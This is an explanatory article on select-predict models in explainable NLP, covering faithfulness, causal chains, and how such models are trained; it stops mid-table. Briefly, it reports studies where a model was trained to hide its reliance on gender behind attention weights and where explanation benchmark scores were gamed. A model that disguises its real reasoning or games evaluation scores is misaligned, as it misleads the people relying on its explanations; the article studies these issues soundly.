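# The selector-predictor pipeline as a causal chain in explainable NLP

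## Highlights, and models that select before they predict

Text classification assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam for an email, or favourable or unfavourable for a review. Neural networks now do most of this work. A network computes the label using a very large number of numerical parameters, and inspecting them reveals almost nothing about why a text received its label. Explainable natural language processing (NLP) is the field that tries to provide that reason.

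A select-predict model is a classifier built from two modules. The selector reads the whole text and picks out some of its words. The predictor receives only these words, which serve as the explanation, and outputs the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe the model as a causal chain in which the selector hides parts of the input, causing the predictor to decide from what remains.

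Take a film review of nine words, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and suppose that a select-predict model labels it favourable and shows "acting" and "superb" as its explanation. Those two words are the highlight. Formally a highlight is a mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry for each word:

| Word | The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
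| Mask h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If x stands for the review, h⊙x stands for the highlighted text, here "acting superb". The sign ⊙ means multiplication position by position. Each word enters a neural network as a list of numbers; multiplying the list by one leaves it alone, and multiplying it by zero wipes it out. Jacovi and Goldberg write the whole model as

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

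The formula is evaluated from the inside out. The selector m_s takes the text x and returns the mask h. The predictor m_p takes what is left of the text after the mask is applied, and its output is the decision of the model m. The text appears twice in the formula because the selector receives all of it, while the predictor receives it only through the mask.

Researchers still build such models. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) train theirs on IMDB film reviews, cut or padded to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They set the selector a target of 10 percent of the tokens, or about 26.

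### From marked-up reviews to a two-module network

People marked the first highlights of this kind. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to get more information from annotators, the people who label training examples by hand. An annotator who has just decided that a review is favourable has already found reasons for that verdict, so they asked annotators to mark those reasons too. Their guidelines asked for words and phrases that indicated whether someone should see the film. Annotators were to mark enough to support the verdict convincingly, without searching each paragraph for more. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews, with an average of 8.55 phrases per review.

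For each marked phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, which the paper calls a contrast example. They then trained a linear classifier with the added requirement that it classify the original more confidently than the copy, by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5 to 92.2 percent.

They also found that training on the marked phrases alone gave worse accuracy than training on reviews with those phrases removed, so the highlights were useful but could not replace the full text. The same words could also support opposite labels. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a favourable label, while another marked part of the same passage as a reason for an unfavourable one. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) then built a statistical model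 of how an annotator chooses which words to mark.

In all this work, people marked the text and machines used the marks. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) reversed this with a network that marks the text for a person to read. It has the two modules described above, a selector and a predictor, which they call the "generator" and the "encoder". Training uses no human highlights. The modules learn together from the labels, and the training objective favours short selections of connected phrases that still predict the label well. Lei and colleagues say a good selection should be short and sufficient to give nearly the same prediction as the full text.

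Lei and colleagues ran their main test on beer reviews in which the writer rates appearance, smell and other aspects separately. For one beer given five stars for its look, the model highlighted "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In 994 reviews where people had labeled each sentence by aspect, 96.3 percent of the words the model selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. A comparison model that ranked words by attention (the weights a network gives to different words as it combines them) reached 80.6 percent when it selected about as many words. This is good evidence that the selector stays on topic by human judgment. A count of on-topic words can't establish whether those words were the network's reasons, so Lei and colleagues relied on the architecture for that.

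Zaidan and colleagues called the marked phrases "rationales", and most NLP papers kept the word. Jacovi and Goldberg use "highlight" instead, arguing that "rationale" has come to refer to several different things and that "rationalization" implies that the model selects words with a human intent it may not have.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes how the model actually reached its decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. In the survey *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2024), Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody, because nobody could understand it. An explanation copied from the audience's own reasons for the same decision would be perfectly plausible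 but would have nothing to do with the model.

An explanation can convince readers without being true, as the nine-word review shows. Through some accident of its training data, a classifier might label the review favourable because "the" occurs in it twice. An explanation that points to "acting" and "superb" would then be false, though it would satisfy almost any reader, while the true explanation would look wrong. Lyu and colleagues note that a reader faced with an odd explanation cannot tell whether the model works oddly or the explanation misdescribes it.

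A false explanation does the most damage when it is convincing. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. A user who treated the attention weights as an explanation would have wrongly concluded that the model had no gender bias. In an earlier opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

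The same piece uses a thought experiment to argue that faithfulness cannot be tested by checking whether explanations help people. In it, a system displays random content words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the good-looking explanations and distrust the others, so they do better at their task, even though the displayed words played no part in the system's decisions.

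### Why the highlight counts as faithful

Most explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that they estimate which words mattered to a classifier after it has been trained. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that this is hard because the numbers a modern network computes at one word's position may carry information from any other word in the text. A heat map that colours "superb" dark red may therefore reflect an unknown interaction among all nine words.

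A select-predict model cuts the text before this mixing starts. Dai and Goebel multiply the mask into the word vectors at the predictor's input, so the unselected words become zeros before the predictor can combine them with the rest. Jain and colleagues go further by training a separate predictor that receives only the extracted snippets. In both designs, the predictor provably cannot use the hidden words. If the unselected word "thin" in the film review is changed to "brilliant" and the selector returns the same mask, the predictor receives the same input and must give the same output.

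For this reason, researchers have accepted such highlights as faithful. Jain and colleagues call their model "faithful by construction". DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a widely used set of explanation benchmarks, regard select-predict models as "inherently faithful" and score their highlights only for agreement with human ones. They add in a footnote that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent. If the two shared internal computations, the predictor could pick up traces of words the selector left out.

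The design proves only that the predictor used no words outside the selection. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) overstates this when it says the design ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". Jain and colleagues are more exact when they call their highlights faithful "with respect to" the predictor. The word scores that guide the selection in their method need not be faithful to anything, because the guarantee concerns only the second step. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* had already advised against taking any model's built-in interpretability on trust, and called for the same tests that post hoc explanations have to pass.

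### Two test scores

The usual tests go by the names sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is about whether the prediction survives on the highlight alone, comprehensiveness about whether it changes once the highlight is gone. DeYoung and colleagues turn both into differences between probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier gives, on the full text, to the label it predicts. Let p(h⊙x) be the probability of that same label given only the highlighted words, and p(x∖h) its probability given the text with those words removed. Then

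sufficiency = p(x) − p(h⊙x)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖h)

A good highlight has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose a classifier gives "favourable" a probability of 0.90 on the full film review, 0.85 on "acting superb" alone, and 0.30 on the review without those words. Sufficiency is 0.05, because little was lost by keeping only the highlight. Comprehensiveness is 0.60, because the decision depended on the removed words. DeYoung and colleagues took the reduced text x∖h from the contrast examples of 2007, where it had been used to aid training, and used it for measurement.

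They compared words ranked by LIME with words in random order, using a film review classifier that reads the full text. LIME is a post hoc method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Averaged over selections from 1 to 50 percent of the text, the LIME ranking scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness and 0.093 on sufficiency, while random order scored 0.058 and 0.330. The scores therefore distinguish an informed choice of words from a random one.

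Some papers set a stricter standard. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) counts a highlight as comprehensive only if the correct label cannot be inferred from the remaining words. If a long review praises a film in ten places, all ten must be marked. Human highlights often fail this standard. Those collected by Zaidan and colleagues were bound to, because the guidelines told annotators not to hunt for every phrase.

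Both scores are computed on texts with words removed, such as "The plot is thin but the is." Lyu and colleagues warn that a classifier may lose confidence on such a text merely because it resembles nothing in the training data. The scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a classifier of medical trial reports with an added procedure for gaming the scores. With randomly chosen words as the explanation, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's performance on its task stayed at 58.2. A high score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness if anyone had a motive to produce it.

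A select-predict model makes its prediction from the highlighted text alone, so it satisfies sufficiency by construction. This is the attraction of the design, but it also means that a sufficiency score gives no information about how the selector chose those words.

### Three uses

Jacovi and Goldberg name three things that people do with a highlight, and each calls for a different inference from it.

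The first is to dispute a decision. Say a city office uses a select-predict model to sort written appeals from people who have lost their housing benefit. It rejects one appeal and highlights "missed two appointments". The appellant can object to the selector by complaining that the model ignored her next sentence, which says she was in hospital. Or she can object to the predictor by arguing that two missed appointments do not justify a rejection. She can safely say that the predictor never received the hospital sentence, but the selector did, and she cannot tell from the highlight whether the sentence counted for or against her there.

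Developers use highlights to debug. A model can assign the wrong label because it looked at the wrong words or because it misjudged the right ones, and the two errors need different repairs. Dai and Goebel show a film review that their smaller model misclassified because of harsh remarks about a television adaptation of the film. A developer who finds those remarks highlighted will work on the selector. If the highlight were "not exactly superb" and the label favourable, she would work on the predictor. Her diagnosis assumes that the selector finds the relevant text and the predictor judges it. But the formula specifies what each module receives without limiting what the selector may work out before it returns a mask.

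The remaining use is advice, where the user does not know the right answer. Suppose a doctor uses a classifier to check whether a trial found that a drug reduces pain, and the output is yes. If the highlight covers the sentence that reports the result, she can read that sentence and will probably trust the answer more. If it covers commas and the word "of", she will trust it less. She is judging the model by how plausible its highlight looks, and the imaginary system with its random content words shows that such a judgement can serve her well even if she learns nothing about the model from it. She can conclude that the predictor received only the highlighted words. Whether she can also take them as the reason for the answer depends on how they were selected.

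## Unfolding causal chains, and why the pipeline is one

A causal chain is a path of events in which each event helps cause the next. Flicking a switch sends a current to a bulb, and the current makes the bulb glow. Psychologists call a cause near the start of a chain distal and a cause near the outcome proximal, so the flick is distal and the current is proximal. In a select-predict model, the selector's choice of words is a distal cause of the decision, and the highlighted text that reaches the predictor is a proximal one.

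A highlight shows the reader only the proximal cause. How much it reveals about the earlier steps depends on the kind of causal chain. Jacovi and Goldberg classify the select-predict model as an "unfolding" chain, a term they take from the psychology of explanation.

Under the standard counterfactual test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. The bulb would have stayed dark if either the flick or the current had been missing, so both count as causes.

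### Five kinds of causal chain

Hilton, McClure and Slugoski (2005), in *The Course of Events*, distinguish five kinds of chain.

| Kind | How the events are related | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The earlier event does not constrain the later one, and the two could swap places without changing the outcome | Two people each toss a coin and win if both coins land heads; it makes no difference who tosses first |
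| Coincidental | The earlier event causes the later one on this occasion but not in general | Someone smokes a cigarette and the house burns down |
| Unfolding | The earlier event strongly constrains the later one, in general as well as on this occasion, and the order cannot change | Someone flicks a switch, a current runs to the bulb, and the bulb glows |
| Opportunity | The earlier event makes the later one possible without bringing it about | An electrician installs a switch, and someone later uses it to turn on the light |
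| Pre-emptive | One event produces the outcome before another event that would also have produced it | A woman unlocks the car with her key just before her husband presses the remote control |

Opportunity chains are easy to confuse with unfolding ones because both have a fixed order, and in both the outcome would not have happened without the earlier event. In an unfolding chain, the outcome follows without anyone having to do more, as when someone flicks a working switch and the bulb glows. An electrician's work on the switch only creates an opportunity, because the light stays off until someone decides to use the switch, which may never happen.

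The counterfactual test can fail in a pre-emptive chain, where a second cause would have produced the same effect without the first. If the woman had left her key in her bag, the remote control would have opened the car anyway. The test therefore wrongly rules out the key as a cause, even though the key did unlock the door.

### Which link people cite

People rarely recite the whole causal chain when they explain an event. Hilton's diagram of a story about a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. Psychologists have therefore studied which links people choose and found that they favor human actions.

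McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains that contained both voluntary actions and physical causes and ended badly, for example in a forest fire. Participants judged how well each cause explained the outcome, how much it affected the outcome's probability, and how far society could control it. They rated voluntary actions as better explanations than physical causes. Perceived control accounted for this preference, while measures based on changes in probability generally failed to predict it. McClure and colleagues suggest that people recognise a social function of explanations, which is to draw attention to causes that society can do something about.

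Hilton, McClure and Slugoski had found a similar preference in opportunity chains. In one of their scenarios, ice on a road caused an accident. Some participants learned that a person had deliberately sprayed the road with water, others that a person had wet it unintentionally, and others that a storm had. Participants rated the deliberate act highest as an explanation, followed by the unintentional act and then the storm. When the earlier and later causes were of the same type, such as two natural events, participants had little preference between them.

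Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people explaining unfolding chains tended to prefer the proximal cause when the whole chain was physical, but the distal cause when that cause was a human action. In a second experiment, these preferences tracked judgments of sufficiency (whether the cause is enough to produce the outcome) more closely than judgments of covariation (whether the outcome comes and goes with the cause). Sufficiency accounted for only part of the preference for human actions.

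A distal cause can also become less convincing as an explanation. *Explanations in Causal Chains* describes two experiments in which subjects observed one example of an unfamiliar kind of thing, in which A always caused B and B always caused C. By default, they judged A to be crucial for C. After learning that the mechanism failed to lead from A to C in other examples of the same kind, they rated A as less crucial even in the first example, where nothing had changed. The paper's interpretation is that people want an explanation to be "exportable", that is, to carry over to similar cases.

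None of these experiments involved text classifiers, but they suggest how readers may interpret a highlight. Readers who recognize that the selector is a mechanism will probably stop at the proximal cause and cite the highlighted words as the reason for the decision. Readers who credit the selector with something like a human choice may look further back, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that people naturally credit models with intentions. In either case, readers' preference for one link does not show that the other links had no effect.

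### Faithfulness as causal attribution

Jacovi and Goldberg borrow a second idea from psychology, the distinction between causal and social attribution. Causal attribution is the account of which steps led to an outcome, while social attribution is the intentions that people read into those steps. Jacovi and Goldberg equate faithfulness with correct causal attribution.

The change makes the usual definition of faithfulness more precise. Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation method faithful if it "accurately describes causal information about the decision process", which leaves open what the description has to cover. In a select-predict model, the causal information is the sequence from selector to predictor. The model's designers built this sequence in, so nobody has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

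This definition also explains why heat maps have been much harder to defend. Several groups have questioned whether the weights in a heat map show which words mattered to a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider these doubts natural, since nobody has proposed a suitable causal chain in which the heat map contributes to the decision. Without such a chain, it is unclear what coloring "superb" dark red implies about the cause of the decision, and therefore what would make that implication true.

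A correct account of the steps can omit most of what happened. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for this in their glossary by describing an interpretation as a "possibly lossy" version of the model's full reasoning. A highlight may therefore be faithful when it records that the predictor received "acting" and "superb", without explaining why the selector chose them.

Neural module networks have the same limitation. These systems assemble a plan out of small neural networks and run it on the data. Researchers have treated the plan as a faithful explanation because it describes the sequence of computations exactly. But each module has a name that suggests what it does, and Subramanian and colleagues did not consider the plans faithful when a module's behaviour did not match its name. Knowing the order of the modules, or a selector's place in the pipeline, is not enough to know what each has learned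 to do.

### Does the unfolding type fit?

In Jacovi and Goldberg's glossary, an unfolding causal chain requires only that the cause occur before the effect. By that definition, the electrician and his switch would also form an unfolding chain. Hilton, McClure and Slugoski's stricter definition requires the earlier event to strongly constrain the later one. Jacovi and Goldberg note that other kinds of chain may also be relevant, but they do not pursue the point. The comparison below, which applies the stricter definition to the pipeline, is therefore not theirs.

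The pipeline clearly meets two parts of that definition. The order is fixed, because the predictor has no input until the selector produces a mask, and the relationship is general, because every text goes through the same two modules. It is less clear whether the selector's step strongly constrains the decision, because that depends on what the selector has learned.

A selector for film reviews might always pass on the sentence about the acting. The predictor then labels the review favourable if that sentence is "The acting is superb" and unfavourable if it is "The acting is wooden". This selector resembles the electrician because it makes a judgment possible without determining which label the predictor later assigns.

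A selector could work out the label from the whole review and then pass on a single word to match, such as "superb" for a favourable review and "wooden" for an unfavourable one. Once it has chosen the word, only one label can follow, so this selector resembles the flick of the switch.

The comparison with the electrician is imperfect because people may never use a switch, but the predictor always runs. A trained network also normally gives the same output for the same input, so in any single run the highlighted text determines the decision, whichever selector produced it. To see the difference between the two selectors, someone has to edit the review, for example by keeping the sentence about the acting and turning the praise in the rest of the review into complaints. The selector that looks for the acting sentence then returns the same mask and the decision stays the same, but the selector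 that works out the label may now get the opposite label and pass a different word to the predictor.

Both kinds of selector fit the formula m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x), so the formula cannot show which kind a model has. Most users who want to rely on highlights would hope for a selector that narrows the text and leaves the decision to the predictor, but a selector that settles the decision better fits the psychological definition of an unfolding chain. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a hidden decision by the selector would disconnect the predictor's step from the real cause of the outcome.

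Enabling steps can themselves be good explanations. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses opportunity chains to explain software agents that learn by trial and error. Thirty participants watched such agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of their behaviour. These explanations mostly referred to a future action that depended on the current one. One participant wrote that attacking requires an army and that training marines provides it. An explanation method based on this pattern then did better than two others in a study with 90 participants. In the game, however, people can watch both the training of the marines and the attack that follows. Users of a select-predict model can see the words the selector chose, but not whether the selector made the decision itself or only enabled it.

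### The pipeline as a causal graph

A causal graph makes it possible to separate the two ways in which a text can affect the decision. Let X stand for the text, H for the mask, Z for the highlighted text and Y for the decision. Three equations define the pipeline:

H = m_s(X)

Z = H ⊙ X

Y = m_p(Z)

Each variable on the right of an equation sends an arrow to the variable on the left:

```
X ─────→ H ─────→ Z ─────→ Y
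│                 ↑
└─────────────────┘
```

Two arrows leave the text, one for each time it appears in the formula. The only arrow into the decision comes from Z.

The guarantee that masking provides follows from that single arrow. Every route from X to Y passes through Z, so once the highlighted text is known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the decision. In the notation of probability,

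P(Y | Z, X) = P(Y | Z)

The left side is the probability of a decision given both the highlighted text and the full text, and the right side is its probability given the highlighted text alone. The two are equal for a deterministic predictor because Y = m_p(Z), so any two texts that produce the same Z must receive the same decision. They are also equal if the predictor makes random choices, as long as the randomness does not depend on the full text.

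The proof requires that no arrow go directly from X to Y. This is the independence that DeYoung and colleagues assumed, because shared computations would add an arrow into Y that bypasses the mask.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) give a more general theory of such diagrams in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, representing many types of AI model as boxes connected by wires. Some of their explanations are "no-influence" arguments, which use a diagram's structure to show that one part cannot affect another. Others alter the diagram, which they call surgery. In the pipeline, surgery could mean fixing the mask by hand, which removes the arrow from X to H.

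Tull and colleagues also point out that drawing a model as a diagram does not make it interpretable, because its components may have no meaning that people can recognise. That applies here, since m_s and m_p are both neural networks and the graph does not show what either has learned. Tull and colleagues also distinguish causal structure inside a model from causal structure in the world. The arrows above are of the first kind, since they describe how a classifier reaches its label and not what makes a film good.

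### What masking does not guarantee

Unselected words can still affect the decision when P(Y | Z, X) = P(Y | Z). Once current reaches the bulb, it glows regardless of what sent the current, but flicking the switch is still a cause of the glow. In a simple chain, once the proximal cause is known, the distal cause adds no information about the outcome, even though it is still a cause.

The unselected words can affect the decision by changing the mask. To separate this route from the direct one, take a text x with mask h = m_s(x), and let x′ be a copy of it in which a different word replaces one of the unselected words. Let m_p stand for the probability that the predictor gives to "favourable". The effect of the replacement with the mask held fixed is

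direct effect = m_p(h ⊙ x′) − m_p(h ⊙ x) = 0

It must be zero, because h ⊙ x′ and h ⊙ x are the same. The effect when the selector is free to respond to the new word is

total effect = m_p(m_s(x′) ⊙ x′) − m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

The cancellation no longer works here because the selector reads the replaced word. This means m_s(x′) may differ from h, and the predictor may then receive different words. The design of a select-predict model does not require the total effect to be zero.

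The four-word review "dull plot, superb acting" shows the difference. Suppose the selector passes on "superb" if the word "acting" is present, and "dull" otherwise. It might learn this rule from reviews in which praise for the acting usually outweighs complaints about the plot, but other praise does not. Suppose also that the predictor gives "favourable" a probability of 0.95 when it receives "superb" and 0.05 when it receives "dull".

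| Text | Mask | Highlighted text | Probability of "favourable" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull plot, superb acting | 0 0 1 0 | superb | 0.95 | Favourable |
| dull plot, superb lighting, with the selector run again | 1 0 0 0 | dull | 0.05 | Unfavourable |
| dull plot, superb lighting, with the original mask | 0 0 1 0 | superb | 0.95 | Favourable |

The model highlights "superb" in the original review and hides "acting". But changing "acting" to "lighting" reverses the decision, because the selector now passes "dull" to the predictor. The total effect is 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.90. If the original mask stays in place, the same change has no effect.

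So "acting" mattered even though the predictor did not read it. The architecture guarantees that the predictor reads no unselected word, but this is no evidence that unselected words don't matter. A reader who sees "acting" left out of the explanation could easily assume that it didn't matter.

The highlight also does not distinguish "acting" from words that were irrelevant. If "clever" replaces "dull" in the original review, the selector still finds "acting" and still passes "superb" to the predictor, so the decision stays favourable. Both "dull" and "acting" have a zero in the mask, even though "dull" made no difference and "acting" determined the outcome.

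A reader who knew the rule might still hesitate to call "acting" the reason. The experiments in *Explanations in Causal Chains* suggest that her answer would depend on how the selector treated the word in other reviews. If it responded to "acting" in this review but ignored it in most others, she would probably find the word a poor explanation even here. She would be judging its value as an explanation, and the edit to "lighting" would still reverse the decision.

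The difference between the two effects matters to the person whose housing appeal was rejected, who wants to know whether the sentence about her hospital stay played any part. The predictor never received that sentence, so editing it while holding the mask fixed cannot change the decision. The city office has to edit the sentence and run both modules again. If the rejection is reversed, the sentence mattered. If the decision stays the same, the test is less informative, because another sentence in her appeal might have led the selector to the same mask, just as the remote control would have opened the car without the key.

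## How the two modules are trained

A selector's training determines whether it looks for the sentence about the acting or works out the label first. The training data normally consist of texts and their labels, without correct masks, so the selector needs another source of feedback. In some methods this feedback comes from the predictor's error, and in others from a separate classifier already trained on the task using the full texts.

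### Why a yes-or-no mask blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. It then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, which shows whether slightly increasing that parameter would raise or lower the loss. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

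This procedure fails at the mask. Suppose the selector gives "superb" a score of 0.62 and passes on every word that scores above 0.5. If a small change to one of the selector's parameters moves the score to 0.63, the mask stays the same, so the predictor receives the same words and the loss does not change. The derivative is zero, which gives the program no direction in which to adjust the parameter. The loss changes only when the score crosses 0.5, and there it jumps, so it has no derivative at that point.

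Trying every mask is also impractical, because a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible masks. The nine-word film review has 512 masks, and a review of 256 tokens has more than 10⁷⁷.

### Sampling masks

Lei and colleagues had the selector output probabilities, written p(h|x), instead of a mask. During training, the program draws a mask at random from these probabilities and passes the highlighted text to the predictor. Each mask still consists of ones and zeros, but a small change to the selector now slightly changes the masks' probabilities, so the average loss over all masks changes smoothly.

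The cost of a single mask has three parts:

cost(h, x, y) = ‖m_p(h ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ h_t + λ₂ Σ |h_t − h_(t−1)|

Here y is the correct answer, which in the main test is a beer rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and h_t is the mask entry for word t. The squared term is the predictor's error. The λ₁ term adds a penalty for each selected word, and the λ₂ term adds one for each switch between zero and one in the mask, which discourages selecting scattered words.

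For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With those weights, the penalty for highlighting "acting" and "superb" in the film review would be 2λ₁ for the two words plus 6λ₁ for the three switches, or 8λ₁. Adding the uninformative word "is" between them would lower the penalty to 5λ₁, because "acting is superb" has three words but only one switch. So a highlight can include a word because it fills a gap, even if it doesn't help the prediction.

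Training looks for the parameters of both modules, θ_s and θ_p, that give the lowest expected cost over the training set:

minimise over θ_s, θ_p:  Σ_(x,y) E_(h ~ p(h|x)) [ cost(h, x, y) ]

For the predictor this is ordinary gradient descent on whatever highlighted text it receives. For the selector, Lei and colleagues use a method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. The derivative of the expected cost is a sum over all masks of the cost times the derivative of p(h|x). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(h|x) turns the sum back into an average:

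∂E[cost] / ∂θ_s = E[ cost(h, x, y) · ∂ log p(h|x) / ∂θ_s ]

The program can estimate an average from a few sampled masks instead of evaluating every mask. In effect, it lowers the probability of each sampled mask in proportion to that mask's loss, so masks with lower loss become relatively more likely.

The estimates are right on average but noisy. For example, a selector might pass on either "superb", with a loss of 0.1, or "thin", with a loss of 0.9. A single parameter s sets the probability of "superb" to 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.5 when s is zero. The true derivative of the expected loss is then −0.2, so raising s lowers the expected loss. Drawing "superb" gives an estimate of +0.05, and drawing "thin" gives −0.45. These average to −0.2, but the estimate from "superb" has the wrong sign and would lower s. A real text has far more than two possible masks to sample from.

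In this design the selector learns only from the predictor's loss and the two penalties. It receives one number for the whole mask, which does not indicate which word was responsible. In Lei and colleagues' learning curves, the highlights were poor early in training and became precise only after some exploration.

The ratings for different aspects of a beer had an average correlation of 63.5 percent, so a selector with smell ratings as its only supervision could do quite well by picking words about taste. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on a less correlated subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect.

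Jain and colleagues later measured how unstable this training could be by running the method five times on short film review sentences, changing only the random seed. With contiguous highlights, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality on which 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. They also had to search extensively for good values of λ₁ and λ₂, and repeat the search whenever they wanted highlights of a different length.

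### Masks with values in between

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, removed the need for REINFORCE by allowing a mask entry to be a fraction. Their selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, for each word. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes the mask entry in three steps:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

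t = l + (r − l) k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first step produces a number k between 0 and 1 from a bell-shaped or U-shaped distribution, depending on a and b. The next stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, for instance to between l = −0.1 and r = 1.1. The last step cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1. With a and b both at 0.5, three draws come out as follows:

| Random number u | k | t after stretching | Mask entry h |
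|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

Over many draws with these settings, about 16 percent of entries are exactly zero, 21 percent are exactly one, and the rest lie in between. The only random quantity is u, which does not depend on the selector. Once u is drawn, an entry such as 0.575 changes smoothly with a and b, so gradients can pass from the predictor through the mask into the selector. Bastings and colleagues call the distribution HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution used in the first step.

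They also replaced the fixed price per word with a target. The expected amount of selected text, R, has an exact formula under HardKuma, so the objective can aim at a chosen amount r:

max over λ, min over θ_s, θ_p:  E[ −log P(y | h ⊙ x) ] + λ (R − r)

The first term is the predictor's loss, which is small when the predictor gives the correct label a high probability. The weight λ rises during training while the selector picks too much text and falls while it picks too little. A similar term controls how often the mask switches between selected and unselected text.

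The selector still learns from the predictor's loss, but the gradient now reaches each word separately. On the beer reviews, 98.1 percent of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 94.8 percent for Bastings and colleagues' own version of the sampling method. The gap was wider for palate, at 89.8 percent compared with 80.5. On film review sentences with five possible labels, the model scored 45.84 percent using about 40 percent of the text. The sampling method scored 42.22 percent, and a classifier given the full text scored 47.4 percent.

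When the trained model is in use, it gives each word a value of zero, one, or something in between, whichever of the three options is most likely. A word with a fractional value enters the predictor at partial strength, which a display that marks words only as selected or unselected doesn't show. The guarantee about hidden words still holds, because a value of exactly zero removes the word from the predictor's input.

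### Training one module after the other

Jain and colleagues abandoned joint training. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency Thresholding), has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and their labels. Use it to score every word, for example by how much attention it gives the word or by how strongly its output responds to the word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed length. These selections form a new dataset in which each text has shrunk to its highlight.
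3. Train a new classifier on this reduced dataset. It becomes the predictor and never sees a full text.

The pipeline trains its two classifiers in sequence, without a joint objective. It first trains the full-text classifier m_f by minimising Σ ℓ(m_f(x), y), where ℓ is the loss. It then fixes the masks h and trains the predictor m_p by minimising Σ ℓ(m_p(h ⊙ x), y). No gradient has to pass through the mask, so the blockage does not arise.

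The selector in FRESH learns from the word scores of a classifier already trained on the task. That classifier has learned which words go with which label, and it processes the whole text before scoring the words. Its scores may therefore reflect a label it has already predicted for the text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't readily explain why it selected a particular highlight.

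Training a separate network to imitate the scores did not improve results. Adding human highlights to that network's training data helped slightly on medical trial reports but not at all on reading comprehension questions.

The methods were compared on five datasets, each time using BERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives the best F1 score for each method.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Sampled masks | HardKuma | FRESH |
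|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AG News (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movies (whole film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH did better than sampling on four of the five datasets and varied much less across seeds, with its attention version staying between 0.80 and 0.82 on SST. HardKuma did far worse than in the tests by Bastings and colleagues, who used older recurrent networks. Jain and colleagues suggest that zeroing out word vectors may disrupt the training of models like BERT. Both jointly trained methods also tended to select either everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut their highlights to the fixed length before classification. This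 may have further disadvantaged both methods, because their predictors had not trained on highlights of that length.

### Interlocking

Besides the noise of REINFORCE, joint training has a second problem, which is that each module's learning depends on the other. The predictor learns only from the words the selector passes on, and the selector learns only from how well the predictor does with them. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) showed that the two can settle on a poor selection that neither module can improve by changing alone.

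Their example is a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. Say that the sentence about the acting is a better guide to the label than the sentence about the plot, and that the selector passes on one of them. The loss then depends on which sentence it picks and which one the predictor has learned to read:

| | Predictor fitted to the acting sentence | Predictor fitted to the plot sentence |
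|---|---|---|
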